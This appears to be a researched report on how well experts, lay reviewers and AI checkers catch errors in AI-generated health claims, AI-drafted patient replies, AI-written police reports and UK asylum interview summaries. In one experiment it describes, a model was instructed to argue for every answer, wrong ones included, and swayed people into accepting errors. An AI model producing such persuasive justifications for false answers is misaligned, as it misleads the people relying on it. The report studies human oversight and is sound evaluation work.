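The posts came from RedHOT, a collection of 22,000 Reddit posts about 24 health conditions. In RedHOT, a claim is a statement suggesting that a treatment or exposure causes an outcome. A language model reduced each claim to three parts to make it searchable: the population (who), the intervention (what they took or did) and the outcome (what changed). Medical researchers usually add a comparator, such as a placebo or another drug, but Joseph and colleagues left it out because people rarely mention one when they write, for example, that vitamin C cured their flu.

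A search program then used the three parts to pick ten abstracts from a database of about 800,000 randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. The clinicians judged how well each abstract matched the claim and whether it supported the claim. They then gave a verdict based only on the abstracts, and could add a second that drew on their own expertise. Each claim took them about 20 minutes.

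Leaving out the comparator can matter a great deal. In one post, a patient with lupus had a doctor who wanted to restart prednisone, a steroid, to reduce kidney inflammation. Six experts read the same ten abstracts. One thought they supported the claim, two thought they partially supported it, one thought they partially refuted it, and one wrote mainly about adding other drugs to steroids. The sixth found no relevant abstract, because every trial gave all its patients prednisone and varied only the other drug. If that is right, the trials could not show what prednisone itself does. Joseph and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the lack of a three-part summary, which they introduced in the next round. But a summary without a comparator would not have exposed this problem.

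Splitting a medical answer into atomic claims also loses context, such as an "only if" condition. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (*MedSNIP*, 2026) had models check medical answers either as atomic claims or as short groups of connected clauses. Using the groups raised GPT-5.4's combined precision and recall score for finding false statements from 0.36 to 0.43. Weaker models gained less, and some did worse when software instead of human annotators produced the groups.

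### Herbs that "regulate" the cycle

One of the Reddit claims shows how much a summary can leave unspecified. The writer takes a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and says it "kind of stops working" in the last ten days of the menstrual cycle. A doctor has suggested contraceptive pills, which the writer would rather avoid. The writer says that some herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle" and asks whether they would also help with ADHD symptoms. The summary lists only people with ADHD, herbs, and regulating the menstrual cycle.

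The experts couldn't agree on what "regulating" meant. Some took it to mean easing the symptoms of menstruation and others skipping periods altogether. The phrase has at least two more plausible readings, and each would need a different trial:

| Reading of "regulating the cycle" | What a trial would measure |
|---|---|
| Easing menstrual symptoms | Pain, mood and similar symptoms |
| Skipping periods | Whether bleeding stops |
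| Making an irregular cycle regular | Cycle length over several months |
| Keeping the ADHD drug effective all month | ADHD symptoms late in the cycle |

A herb could do one of these things and none of the others. The summary also narrowed the claim to people with ADHD, though the writer had said that herbs regulate the cycle, presumably in anyone who menstruates. One expert remarked that trials matching the description were unlikely to exist. A good trial in women without ADHD might have addressed the original claim but would have looked like a poor match for the summary.

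The experts also rejected the writer's premise that the drug's effect varies with the menstrual cycle, then disagreed about whether a false premise should count against the claim. One called ADHD a "red herring" with no bearing on menstruation. The research doesn't prove the writer right, but a reply calling the premise false would have been too confident. In *Female-specific pharmacotherapy in ADHD*, a 2023 case series by de Jong, Wynchank and colleagues, nine women took a higher dose of their stimulant in the week before their period, and all nine reported improvement. There was no control group, so their expectations might explain the result, and the review *Menstrual Cycle-Related Hormonal Fluctuations in ADHD* describes the evidence on symptoms as limited. *ADHD and the female reproductive stages*, a survey of 602 women, found irregular cycles in 33.4% of those with ADHD and 20.0% of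 those without. A search confined to randomised trials would have missed both the case series and the survey.

### What five claims can show

The study ran in three rounds, with new claims each time. Before the last round, the team added the three-part summaries, improved the search, clarified the instructions and tried to filter out claims that no trial could test. Five experts then judged five claims. They found no relevant abstract in 20 of the 25 judgements, including all five judgements on three of the claims.

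Joseph and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. A value of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the amount of agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

| What the experts judged | Round 1 (10 claims) | Round 2 (5 claims) | Final round (5 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the trial's intervention | 0.355 | 0.131 | 0.714 |
| Relevance of the abstract overall | 0.347 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
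| Verdict from the abstracts | 0.191 | −0.011 | 0.124 |
| Verdict using expert opinion | not collected | −0.120 | −0.184 |

By the end, the experts mostly agreed on whether a trial had tested the right treatment, but not on whether the trial helped to assess the claim.

The kappa of 0.124 makes the experts' agreement look worse than it was. The published figures imply that any two experts gave the same verdict from the abstracts about 70% of the time. But four-fifths of all verdicts were "no relevant abstracts", so two people choosing at random in the same proportions would agree about 66% of the time. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, here (0.70 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.12. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of the disputed passages they reviewed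 from chatbot answers, but a similar chance-corrected measure was only 0.05 because nearly all the verdicts were "error".

The negative kappa for expert opinion is harder to discount, although the experts could decline to give an opinion and may have disagreed partly about when to do so.

Five claims, three from a cystic fibrosis forum and two from an ADHD forum, are too few to estimate how often any of this happens. Even if the five were a random sample, finding three uncheckable claims would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. All the disagreement over the verdict from the abstracts comes from the other two claims. Because the claims changed between rounds, the study can't show whether the improvements to the method helped. It does show that qualified people can read the same post and the same abstracts and reach different verdicts for defensible reasons. For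 such a claim, a program's measured accuracy depends on which expert's verdict is treated as correct. The published version of *Decide less, communicate more* (2026) describes itself as a position paper developed with expert input, which seems a fair description.

### Asking back

Joseph and colleagues therefore argue against giving a single verdict, because it combines a guess about what the writer meant, a reading of the evidence and an opinion about how much a partial falsehood matters. They illustrate how such opinions can differ with a post about pineapple juice for sinus trouble. Suppose the writer expects relief within days, but the juice works more slowly, if at all. One expert might call the claim slightly wrong, and another seriously misleading because someone could rely on juice instead of treatment. In the study's group discussions, experts often accepted each other's explanations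 even when they had chosen different labels.

They propose a system that talks to the patient. It would ask the writer of the ADHD post what "regulating" means and what the herbs are meant to do, and it would point out any doubtful assumptions. If it found no evidence, it would suggest a related question that research can answer, or decline to give a verdict if there were no such question. When the writer isn't available, it could answer each plausible reading separately. Where experts disagree, it would explain their views instead of averaging them.

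Joseph and colleagues did not build this system, so there is no evidence yet that patients would answer its questions or make better decisions afterwards. Steering people towards answerable questions is also risky, because those may not be the questions that worry them. Still, asking a question takes little effort, and the reply sometimes changes the advice completely.

*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) describes an experiment with an invented patient, a 23-year-old who thinks she might be pregnant and tells a chatbot that she takes "acne capsules". The capsules are isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. The researchers asked two models what else they would want to know. GPT-4o's response included a request for details of the acne medicine. The response from OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, raised six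 other topics but not the medicine.

### A fact-check at the patient's request

Ryan and colleagues then had the patient name the drug, get an answer from GPT-4o, and ask both models to check it. In one prompt, the patient asked whether the answer was true, and in another, asked for any contradictions. Three pharmacists checked the same answer by hand, listing its claims and searching Google and PubMed, a database of medical research.

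| | Pharmacists | GPT-4o | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims identified | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Judged true | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Judged mostly true | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Time | 18 minutes on average | 42 seconds | 33 minutes |

Both models agreed with the pharmacists 86% of the time. But the pharmacists found no false claims in the answer, so a checker that marked everything true would have done just as well. OpenBioLLM-70B was slow because the team ran it on a setup that wasn't built for speed.

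The answer did have two faults, and both could harm the patient. It first told her to stop isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, but its conclusion told her to stop immediately. The pharmacists thought she should stop without waiting for a test. GPT-4o searched for contradictions but missed this one, and instead suggested additions such as mental health support. The answer also understated the importance of folic acid and didn't explain that it lowers the risk of some birth defects. Both models passed that advice as true. A list of true claims doesn't show whether the advice is consistent or complete.

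The pharmacists took part only for the experiment, so in ordinary use the patient would be the only reviewer. She would see the answer and a column of favourable verdicts, and may well trust the answer more because she had checked it. Ryan and colleagues advise against using such models in routine practice unless a clinician verifies the output. They ran their tests in September 2024 and January 2025. A current model would be more likely to detect the contradiction, but it would still have to guess at anything the patient had left out.

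### Claims that do have an answer

Many medical claims are clearer than the one about herbs. Ryan and colleagues also tested models on 20 short statements, half true and half false. One concerned whether trifluoperazine, an antipsychotic, is safe for patients with a particular adrenal tumour (it isn't). GPT-4o matched the pharmacists on all 20 and OpenBioLLM-70B on 19. Each statement named a drug and a condition or use, and standard references cover most such pairs. For claims like these, a system should give a plain verdict rather than respond with questions.

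Social media posts can also contain checkable claims. For *RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026), clinicians marked health claims in 336 TikTok videos about pregnancy and the months after birth. They agreed about the claims' accuracy 83% of the time, but that figure is probably raised by the team's decision to keep only claims on which at least two clinicians agreed. The best model tested judged whole videos with 84.2% accuracy. Models generally did about 15% worse on whole videos than on single claims, so even here part of the difficulty is finding the claim.

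Experts can also be wrong about claims that have a definite answer. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid test claims, most of them with planted errors, among statements from AI-written research reports. Specialists working in their own fields, which were mostly not medical, judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The team then showed them the verdicts and evidence of AI checkers that disagreed with a claim's current label. After four rounds of settling these disputes, accuracy reached 90.9%. So disagreement between experts doesn't by itself show that a claim is ambiguous, because one of them may have missed something that better evidence would correct.

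### Better searches and finer labels

That result suggests that the experts in Joseph and colleagues' study may have needed better evidence, and the study can't rule this out. The experts didn't search for themselves, so "no relevant abstracts" may mean that no trial exists or that the program missed it. In an earlier test, the best search methods found trials on the right patients or the right outcome more easily than trials that matched the whole claim. On a scale from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (relevant), they scored above 2 for population and for outcome, but averaged only about 1.7 for overall relevance.

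A better search cannot settle a claim if nobody has run a relevant trial. Some claims contain no intervention to test, and some interventions would be unethical to try on people. Other claims involve an impractical combination, such as one post about grapefruit and a particular epilepsy drug, or would produce results of no use to medicine. In a collection of 750 consumer-health claims used by Iqbal and colleagues, experts had found insufficient evidence for a verdict on 423 (56%). In the team's own test on medical answers, letting GPT-5.4 search the web and PubMed raised its score for finding false statements only from 0.491 to 0.497. The search mainly helped the system decide when to abstain. When it withheld its less confident verdicts, the score rose to 0.552, but it then covered only 61% of the statements.

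Finer labels could separate questions that a single verdict combines. Iqbal and colleagues labelled each statement for whether it is true in general and, separately, for whether it is right for the patient who asked. The two labels differed for 4.9% of statements, where a single label would be wrong on one of the two questions. However, annotators agreed less about the patient (a kappa of 0.47) than about the general truth (0.66), even though they could see physicians' earlier verdicts. Adding more grades of truth would probably help less. Joseph and colleagues already offered "partially supports" and "partially refutes", and a longer scale would give two experts who interpret "regulating" differently more ways to disagree.

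### What another reviewer can add

A second review catches errors that the first one missed. Cecil and Freedman had medical professionals, students and AI researchers review chatbot answers to health questions, then sent disputed passages to medical experts and professional fact-checkers. Judged by those later verdicts, an individual first reviewer found only about a fifth of the errors. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors when judged by the medical experts' verdicts and 80% when judged by the fact-checkers'.

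The choice of standard affected the results even more for false alarms. When Cecil and Freedman counted only passages on which all the first reviewers agreed, GPT-5's flags had a precision of 2%. After the experts ruled on the disputed passages, the precision was 90%. Some of that gain may be undeserved, because the experts read GPT-5's comments before giving their final verdicts, and the comments could have swayed them. The later reviewers, who were medical experts and fact-checkers, gave the same verdict on only 73% of the disputed passages. In 12% of their judgements, the medical experts first said they needed to do more research.

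An organisation can settle such disputes by adding a reviewer and taking a vote, which may be enough when the problem is a missed error. For the lupus post, reviewers taking a vote would probably have rated prednisone as supported to some degree and discarded the observation that none of the trials had tested it. For the ADHD post, a vote would have shown which meaning of "regulating" the most clinicians favoured, but only the writer knew which meaning was intended.

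An auditor has to decide what counts as an error before measuring how many errors a reviewer catches. Planted errors have known answers, so an auditor can learn little from them about how reviewers handle ambiguous posts. To tell a mistake from a different reading of an ambiguous post, the auditor needs each reviewer's label, their interpretation of the claim and the evidence behind their verdict.

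## Whether reviewers notice errors in AI drafts and answers

Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 used material with known errors to measure how well people caught them while working with an AI system. One tested physicians, and the other three tested paid lay volunteers.

### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, an article in Medical Economics, reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with patients' portal messages. It describes a simulation of this work that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, edited them as they saw fit, and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained significant errors.

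Two of these errors were distortions: a misspelled drug name and out-of-date advice on covid vaccination. The other two were omissions, and were more dangerous. One draft did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. Another gave general remarks about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill quickly.

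PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would notice four errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five addressed the ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the errors, so a typical physician caught one or two. One physician caught all four.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error in the AI drafts. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, so four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have wrongly concluded that these physicians had reviewed the drafts carefully.

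The physicians' opinions of the drafts would have been no better as a check. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one faulty reply.

The simulation included one example of each kind of error, so it can't show which kinds physicians miss most. It also can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft, because every physician had one.

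### What the simulation leaves out

In a real clinic, physicians can ignore the draft and write a reply from scratch, and many do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses*, a study of 75 health professionals at a New York health system, found from audit logs that overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low adoption in live trials, and says that nearly all drafts needed editing. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, in which drafts often missed the clinical context. Physicians at work may therefore discard many bad drafts like those used in the simulation.

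Clinicians in practice may also know the patient or phone the family, and a worried parent can write again. But they work with interruptions and a full inbox, and nobody is studying their replies. It's hard to say whether these differences raise or lower the miss rate overall. Studies of AI drafts commonly measure how much clinicians change them, but the simulation shows that this reveals little about whether they caught the errors.

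### When correcting takes effort

Bengio and colleagues list the effort of making corrections among the causes of automation bias. They cite an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) with 2,784 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, with errors modelled on those that language models make.

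Some participants, chosen at random, only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. The others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter it made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the team adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

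Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid work as weak, and it may not be the whole explanation. Someone who has to supply the right figure must go back to the table, and may discover there that the AI was right. Still, if a missed error in a clinic letter is much worse than an unnecessary correction, a form that demands extra work for every correction could make patients less safe without changing the accuracy score. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the figures and another correct those marked wrong, but they did not test this.

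Whether participants caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on effort. They caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules explained at the start of the task. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. These rates come from a handful of tables and could be quite different for other documents.

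A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation among the minority of participants who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, but it suggests that enthusiasts for a system shouldn't be the only people who test it.

### Source passages or a second model's opinion

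*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of checking AI answers. The researchers asked 162 members of the public to check answers to questions about three popular science articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw only another language model's explanation.

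| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The estimates are calculated from the other figures. If 30% of answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. Irons and colleagues instead report effect sizes. Detection with the explanation was 1.18 standard deviations lower than with the whole article and 1.78 lower than with passages.

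The explanation cut the time nearly in half, and overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. But people who read the explanation accepted almost every answer, so they were right about the many correct ones and missed most of the wrong ones.

The explanations were biased, however, because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. They told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and say whether it was correct. (For some wrong answers, the model argued against the answer anyway.) The experiment therefore shows how easily a plausible argument persuades people, but gives little evidence of how well an honest second check would work. An independent checker would help by flagging some errors, but when it wrongly accepted a claim, its explanation might well have the same effect.

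Unexpectedly, the explanation also increased trust in the AI that had written the answers. Participants who saw the explanation rated their trust in the AI at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group with the article and 4.3 in the group with passages. They trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

The choice of aid mattered little for simple answers such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the explanation, and people with passages were in between. Passages probably helped less than the whole article because a few paragraphs chosen for their similarity to an answer are unlikely to reveal what the answer leaves out. This result is a reason to show clinicians the retrieved notes before the explanation on VeriFact's score sheets.

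### True figures and false conclusions

People can miss a claim that misleads without misstating a number, even when they have all the data. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension for checking articles based on data, with an automatic verdict, a chatbot, a searchable table and a tool for making charts. Twenty-two people with university degrees, most comfortable with charts and AI, used it on an article about the film industry. The researchers wrote the article to include three true claims, two misleading ones and one that the data could not settle.

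| Claims | Automatic check right | Participants right |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 verdicts | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

On misleading claims, the participants gave three more correct verdicts than the automatic check. That difference is too small to show that people outperform it, especially as there were only two such claims and participants could consult the check before deciding. The check ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

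Most of the mistakes came from the article's claim that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which it based on dramas having the highest average rating in the dataset. A chart would confirm the ratings but would not show whether the conclusion follows from them. Participants in the emissions experiment were similarly good at matching a figure to a table but poor at deciding whether it was the right figure to use. People who missed a misleading claim mostly marked it as verified, and average confidence in "verified" verdicts was 6.6 out of 7.

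### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Errors were common in all four experiments:

| Study | Reviewers | Share of faulty items | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | About a third |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 lay crowdworkers | 4 of the 7 scored tables | 31–82%, depending on the error |
| Irons and colleagues | 162 lay volunteers | 30% of answers | About 40–81%, depending on the aid |
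| Nguyen-Truong and colleagues | 22 lay readers with degrees | 2 of 6 claims misleading, 1 unverifiable | 52% of misleading claims |

Errors can be much rarer in real work. One judge rated only about 2% of the claims in Liu and colleagues' hospital summaries as unsupported. Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors when there are fewer of them.

Biro and colleagues suggest that reviewers became complacent even within the simulation's 18 drafts, because most of the drafts were fine and complacency grows with a system's reliability. The simulation didn't test this idea. Beck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on an algorithm after it had performed well, and made more errors when they saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses.

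Beck and colleagues' result is evidence against this effect setting in quickly. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and the two groups did equally well on the remaining seven. But ten tables take only minutes, and the researchers accept that their task may have been too short for fatigue or changes in behaviour to appear. None of the four experiments compared rare errors with frequent ones over a long period of work.

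Rarity can also lower the catch rate of a reviewer who never gets tired or complacent. Suppose each draft gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion, on a scale where sound drafts average 0 and faulty ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer objects to any draft above a threshold. If a share *p* of drafts is faulty, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall is

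1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) / *p*).

As errors become rarer, this threshold rises, because a suspicious-looking draft is more likely to be a sound one that happens to look odd. The effect is large:

| Faulty drafts | What the reviewer tries to minimise | Threshold | Errors caught | Sound drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Number of mistakes | 1.42 | 72% | 8% |
| 2% | Number of mistakes | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
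| 2% | Harm, if a missed error is 49 times as bad as a false alarm | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling faulty drafts from sound ones in every row, and only the willingness to object changes. In a thousand drafts with 20 errors, the second-row reviewer finds three or four. The third-row reviewer finds about 17 but also flags about 155 sound drafts. An organisation that cares about severe errors has to accept those false alarms. If it complains about delays each time a reviewer stops a sound draft, it makes reviewers less willing to object, like the one in the second row.

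The numbers are invented, and real reviewers don't calculate thresholds, but the example shows why reviewers may catch a much smaller share of errors in work where 2% of items are faulty than in a test where 30% are.

### Changing how people review

Having reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's should help them notice errors, since they can't rely on an answer they haven't seen, but none of the four experiments tested this. In the film study, six of the 22 participants tended to check the data themselves before consulting the AI. One said that a chart gave them 90% confidence and that they used the automatic check for the rest. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues do not report whether these six were more accurate. Even if they were, the reason might be their skill with data, because the participants themselves chose to work this way.

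Judging everything first also means doing most of the work twice. It would take less work to have the physician read the patient's message and record whether it is urgent before the draft appears. This step would target the two most dangerous errors in Biro and colleagues' simulation. The plan to have clinicians name a few critical facts before they read an AI-written discharge summary is based on the same idea.

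There is better evidence for linking to the source, at least for lay reviewers. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the passages gave most of the benefit of the whole article and took less time. But a link helps only when the source can reveal the error. A link to current guidance might have revealed that the vaccination advice was out of date. The physician didn't need an extract from the medical record to recognise the ketoacidosis, because the symptoms were already in the message, but did need to know what those symptoms meant.

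If reviewers see a model's explanation, it may help to include arguments both for and against the claim. Irons and colleagues cite earlier tests in which this reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

The evidence for giving each reviewer fewer items is mostly indirect. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people followed a machine's suggestions more closely when they had little time. In their own experiment, total time barely correlated with accuracy, though slower participants caught more errors once the analysis accounted for other differences between people. They also raised more false alarms. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed two thirds of the errors in a batch of only 18 items, so a short queue is not enough by itself.

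An organisation can also shorten the queue by not creating unnecessary drafts. The New York health system generated a draft for every patient message, including the 80% that received no response.

### Planted errors in police reports

Planting errors in live work is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. A rare example is Draft One, police software made by Axon, the body camera and Taser company. It transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses an OpenAI model to turn the transcript into a police report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and copies the text into the department's records. Axon calls this an "officer-in-the-loop" approach.

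A police officer reviewing an AI-drafted report has an advantage over most reviewers because they were present at the event. But memory changes easily, and Stanley (2024) warns in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, that reading an AI's account could alter what the officer remembers. The AI could also make a severe error, such as recording a suspect's "yeah" as an admission when the suspect only meant that they were listening. In minor cases, the report may be the only account a prosecutor sees apart from the defendant's.

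Draft One has two features meant to make officers read the text. It always leaves bracketed blanks for details the officer must add. A department can also turn on a setting that randomly inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, for the officer to find and delete.

Most departments don't seem to want the second feature. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that feedback was "not-great" and that most agencies said they wouldn't use it. In Colorado, according to Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol*, the Frederick and Wheat Ridge police use the setting, while Arvada and Westminster have disabled it. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discusses a *Mother Jones* investigation that found the same pattern more widely. Meanwhile, KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports*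 (2026) says that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI for reports.

Deleting the squirrel shows only that the officer read that sentence. Real errors are less conspicuous. In a demonstration that Westword attended, Draft One changed the name "Martines" to "Martinez" and "vape pen" to "bank pen". The officer caught both, but the call was staged, a reporter was watching, and the conversation had ended only minutes before. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse reports written with AI, partly because they expect officers to miss the smallest errors.

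To measure how well officers check reports, a department would have to plant errors that resemble real ones, such as a wrong name or a missing "not". These are much more dangerous than an obvious error such as a squirrel. If an officer misses one and the software fails to remove it, a false statement that the department wrote on purpose could end up in court. A safe system would need to list every planted error, hold the report until each one is removed, and then tell the officer what they missed.

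A department would need to plant many errors to measure how often its officers catch them. An officer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could be from about 46% to 72%. At one planted error a week, reaching 50 would take about a year. The department could get a usable figure sooner by pooling its officers' results, and it should count severe errors separately.

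Realistic planted errors might also improve attention by making errors less rare. In the earlier example, a reviewer who tries to make the fewest mistakes catches 17% of errors when 2% of drafts are faulty. If planting raises that share to 10%, the same reviewer catches 46% of both real and planted errors. This works only if reviewers can't tell the two apart. If the planted errors are about flying squirrels, reviewers can learn to look for squirrels. Beck and colleagues suggest scattering planted items through a task and adjusting the work according to how people respond, but this too is untested.

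Having a second person review the same draft is a weaker audit, because both people start from the same text and may miss the same errors. Beck and colleagues make this point about studies that use agreement between reviewers to measure quality.

Draft One's design makes other kinds of audit difficult. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) found that the software does not keep the original draft, so a supervisor can't compare it with the final report to see which errors the officer corrected. An Axon product manager said the company wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers. According to EFF's guide to requesting police records, the logs cover only three Draft One activities: requesting a draft, signing the statement and changing the settings. They don't record whether an officer noticed a planted sentence. Axon also told the Frederick police about a bug that, on at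 least three occasions, had let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

When EFF published its investigation, the California Assembly was considering SB 524, a bill that would require police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. An auditor could then compare both with the recording and count the errors that officers had corrected, missed or added.

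## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims largely on what claimants tell its officials in an interview. Since April 2026, it has used a language model to summarise these interviews for the caseworkers who decide the claims. An auditor can check each summary against the interview transcript, which stays on file, whereas Draft One doesn't keep its first drafts of police reports. The Home Office and its critics disagree about how much of this checking is needed and whether the claimant should take part.

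### From transcript to summary

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of a claimant's main interview, which can be 50 pages or longer, into a short document for the caseworker. The tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about a claimant's country by searching and summarising the Home Office's country notes.

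*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, sets out the two-stage test that the caseworker then applies. The caseworker first decides whether the claimant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that could lead to persecution, and really fears being persecuted. If so, the caseworker decides whether the claimant is reasonably likely to be persecuted on return. Claimants often have few documents, so the decision depends heavily on whether the caseworker believes their account.

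In an invented example, Mr Tesfaye, a claimant from Ethiopia, tells an official on arrival that police arrested him on 3 March 2023. In his main interview he gives the date as 12 March. When the interviewer asks why, he explains that the arrest was on the third day of Megabit, an Ethiopian month that begins on 10 March, and that he had converted the date wrongly. He also has a doctor's letter from 20 March describing his injuries.

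If the summary changes 12 March to 12 May (a distortion), the doctor's letter seems to predate the arrest and may look forged. If it gives both March dates but leaves out the explanation (an omission), Mr Tesfaye appears to have changed his story. The transcript would clear up either problem, but a caseworker who relies on the summary has a reason to doubt him and may then doubt the rest of his account. Errors can also help a claimant, for instance by leaving out a contradiction he couldn't explain.

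### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested the tool in two decision-making units, for eight weeks in May and June 2024 and another eight in September and October. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used it and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. That implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. Other units tested Asylum Policy Search on 270 cases, with a comparison group of 214, and it saved an average of 37 minutes.

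Opinions of the summaries were mixed. Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase, and the Home Office excluded the second survey because just six replied. The published percentages therefore represent very few people:

| Caseworkers' view of the summaries | Share | Approximate number out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 |
| Would continue using the tool | 65% | 17 |
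| Gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 |
| Not fully confident in the information | 23% | 6 |

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, although the Home Office said it could reconsider. A caseworker who wanted to check the date of Mr Tesfaye's arrest would have had to search the transcript. Some caseworkers said the tool saved them little time because it lacked references.

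Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Quality reviewers later checked a sample of decisions from both groups. They upheld a similar share in each group, and none of their reasons for faulting a decision involved the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality.

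That conclusion applies only to summaries that specialists had already approved. The pilot can't show what happens when a caseworker receives one of the other 9%. Screening every summary in normal use would also be impractical, because the checking would probably use up the time saved, as with hospital summaries.

Even for the approved summaries, the test could have missed a substantial effect. If the reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and faulted 10% of the decisions in each group, the true rates could still have differed by about seven percentage points in either direction. The reviewers checked only a sample, so the real uncertainty was larger.

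The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small, that the units were not representative and that the data came from caseworkers' own reports. It recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards. Norris (2026), the asylum minister at the time, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the Cabinet Office's evaluation taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods.

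### The checks after the rollout

The summarisation tool went into operation on 27 April 2026, according to another answer by Norris. Specialists at the Home Office then checked a dip sample instead of every summary. In October, Open Rights Group reported that the specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports 45 failures in 203 checks.

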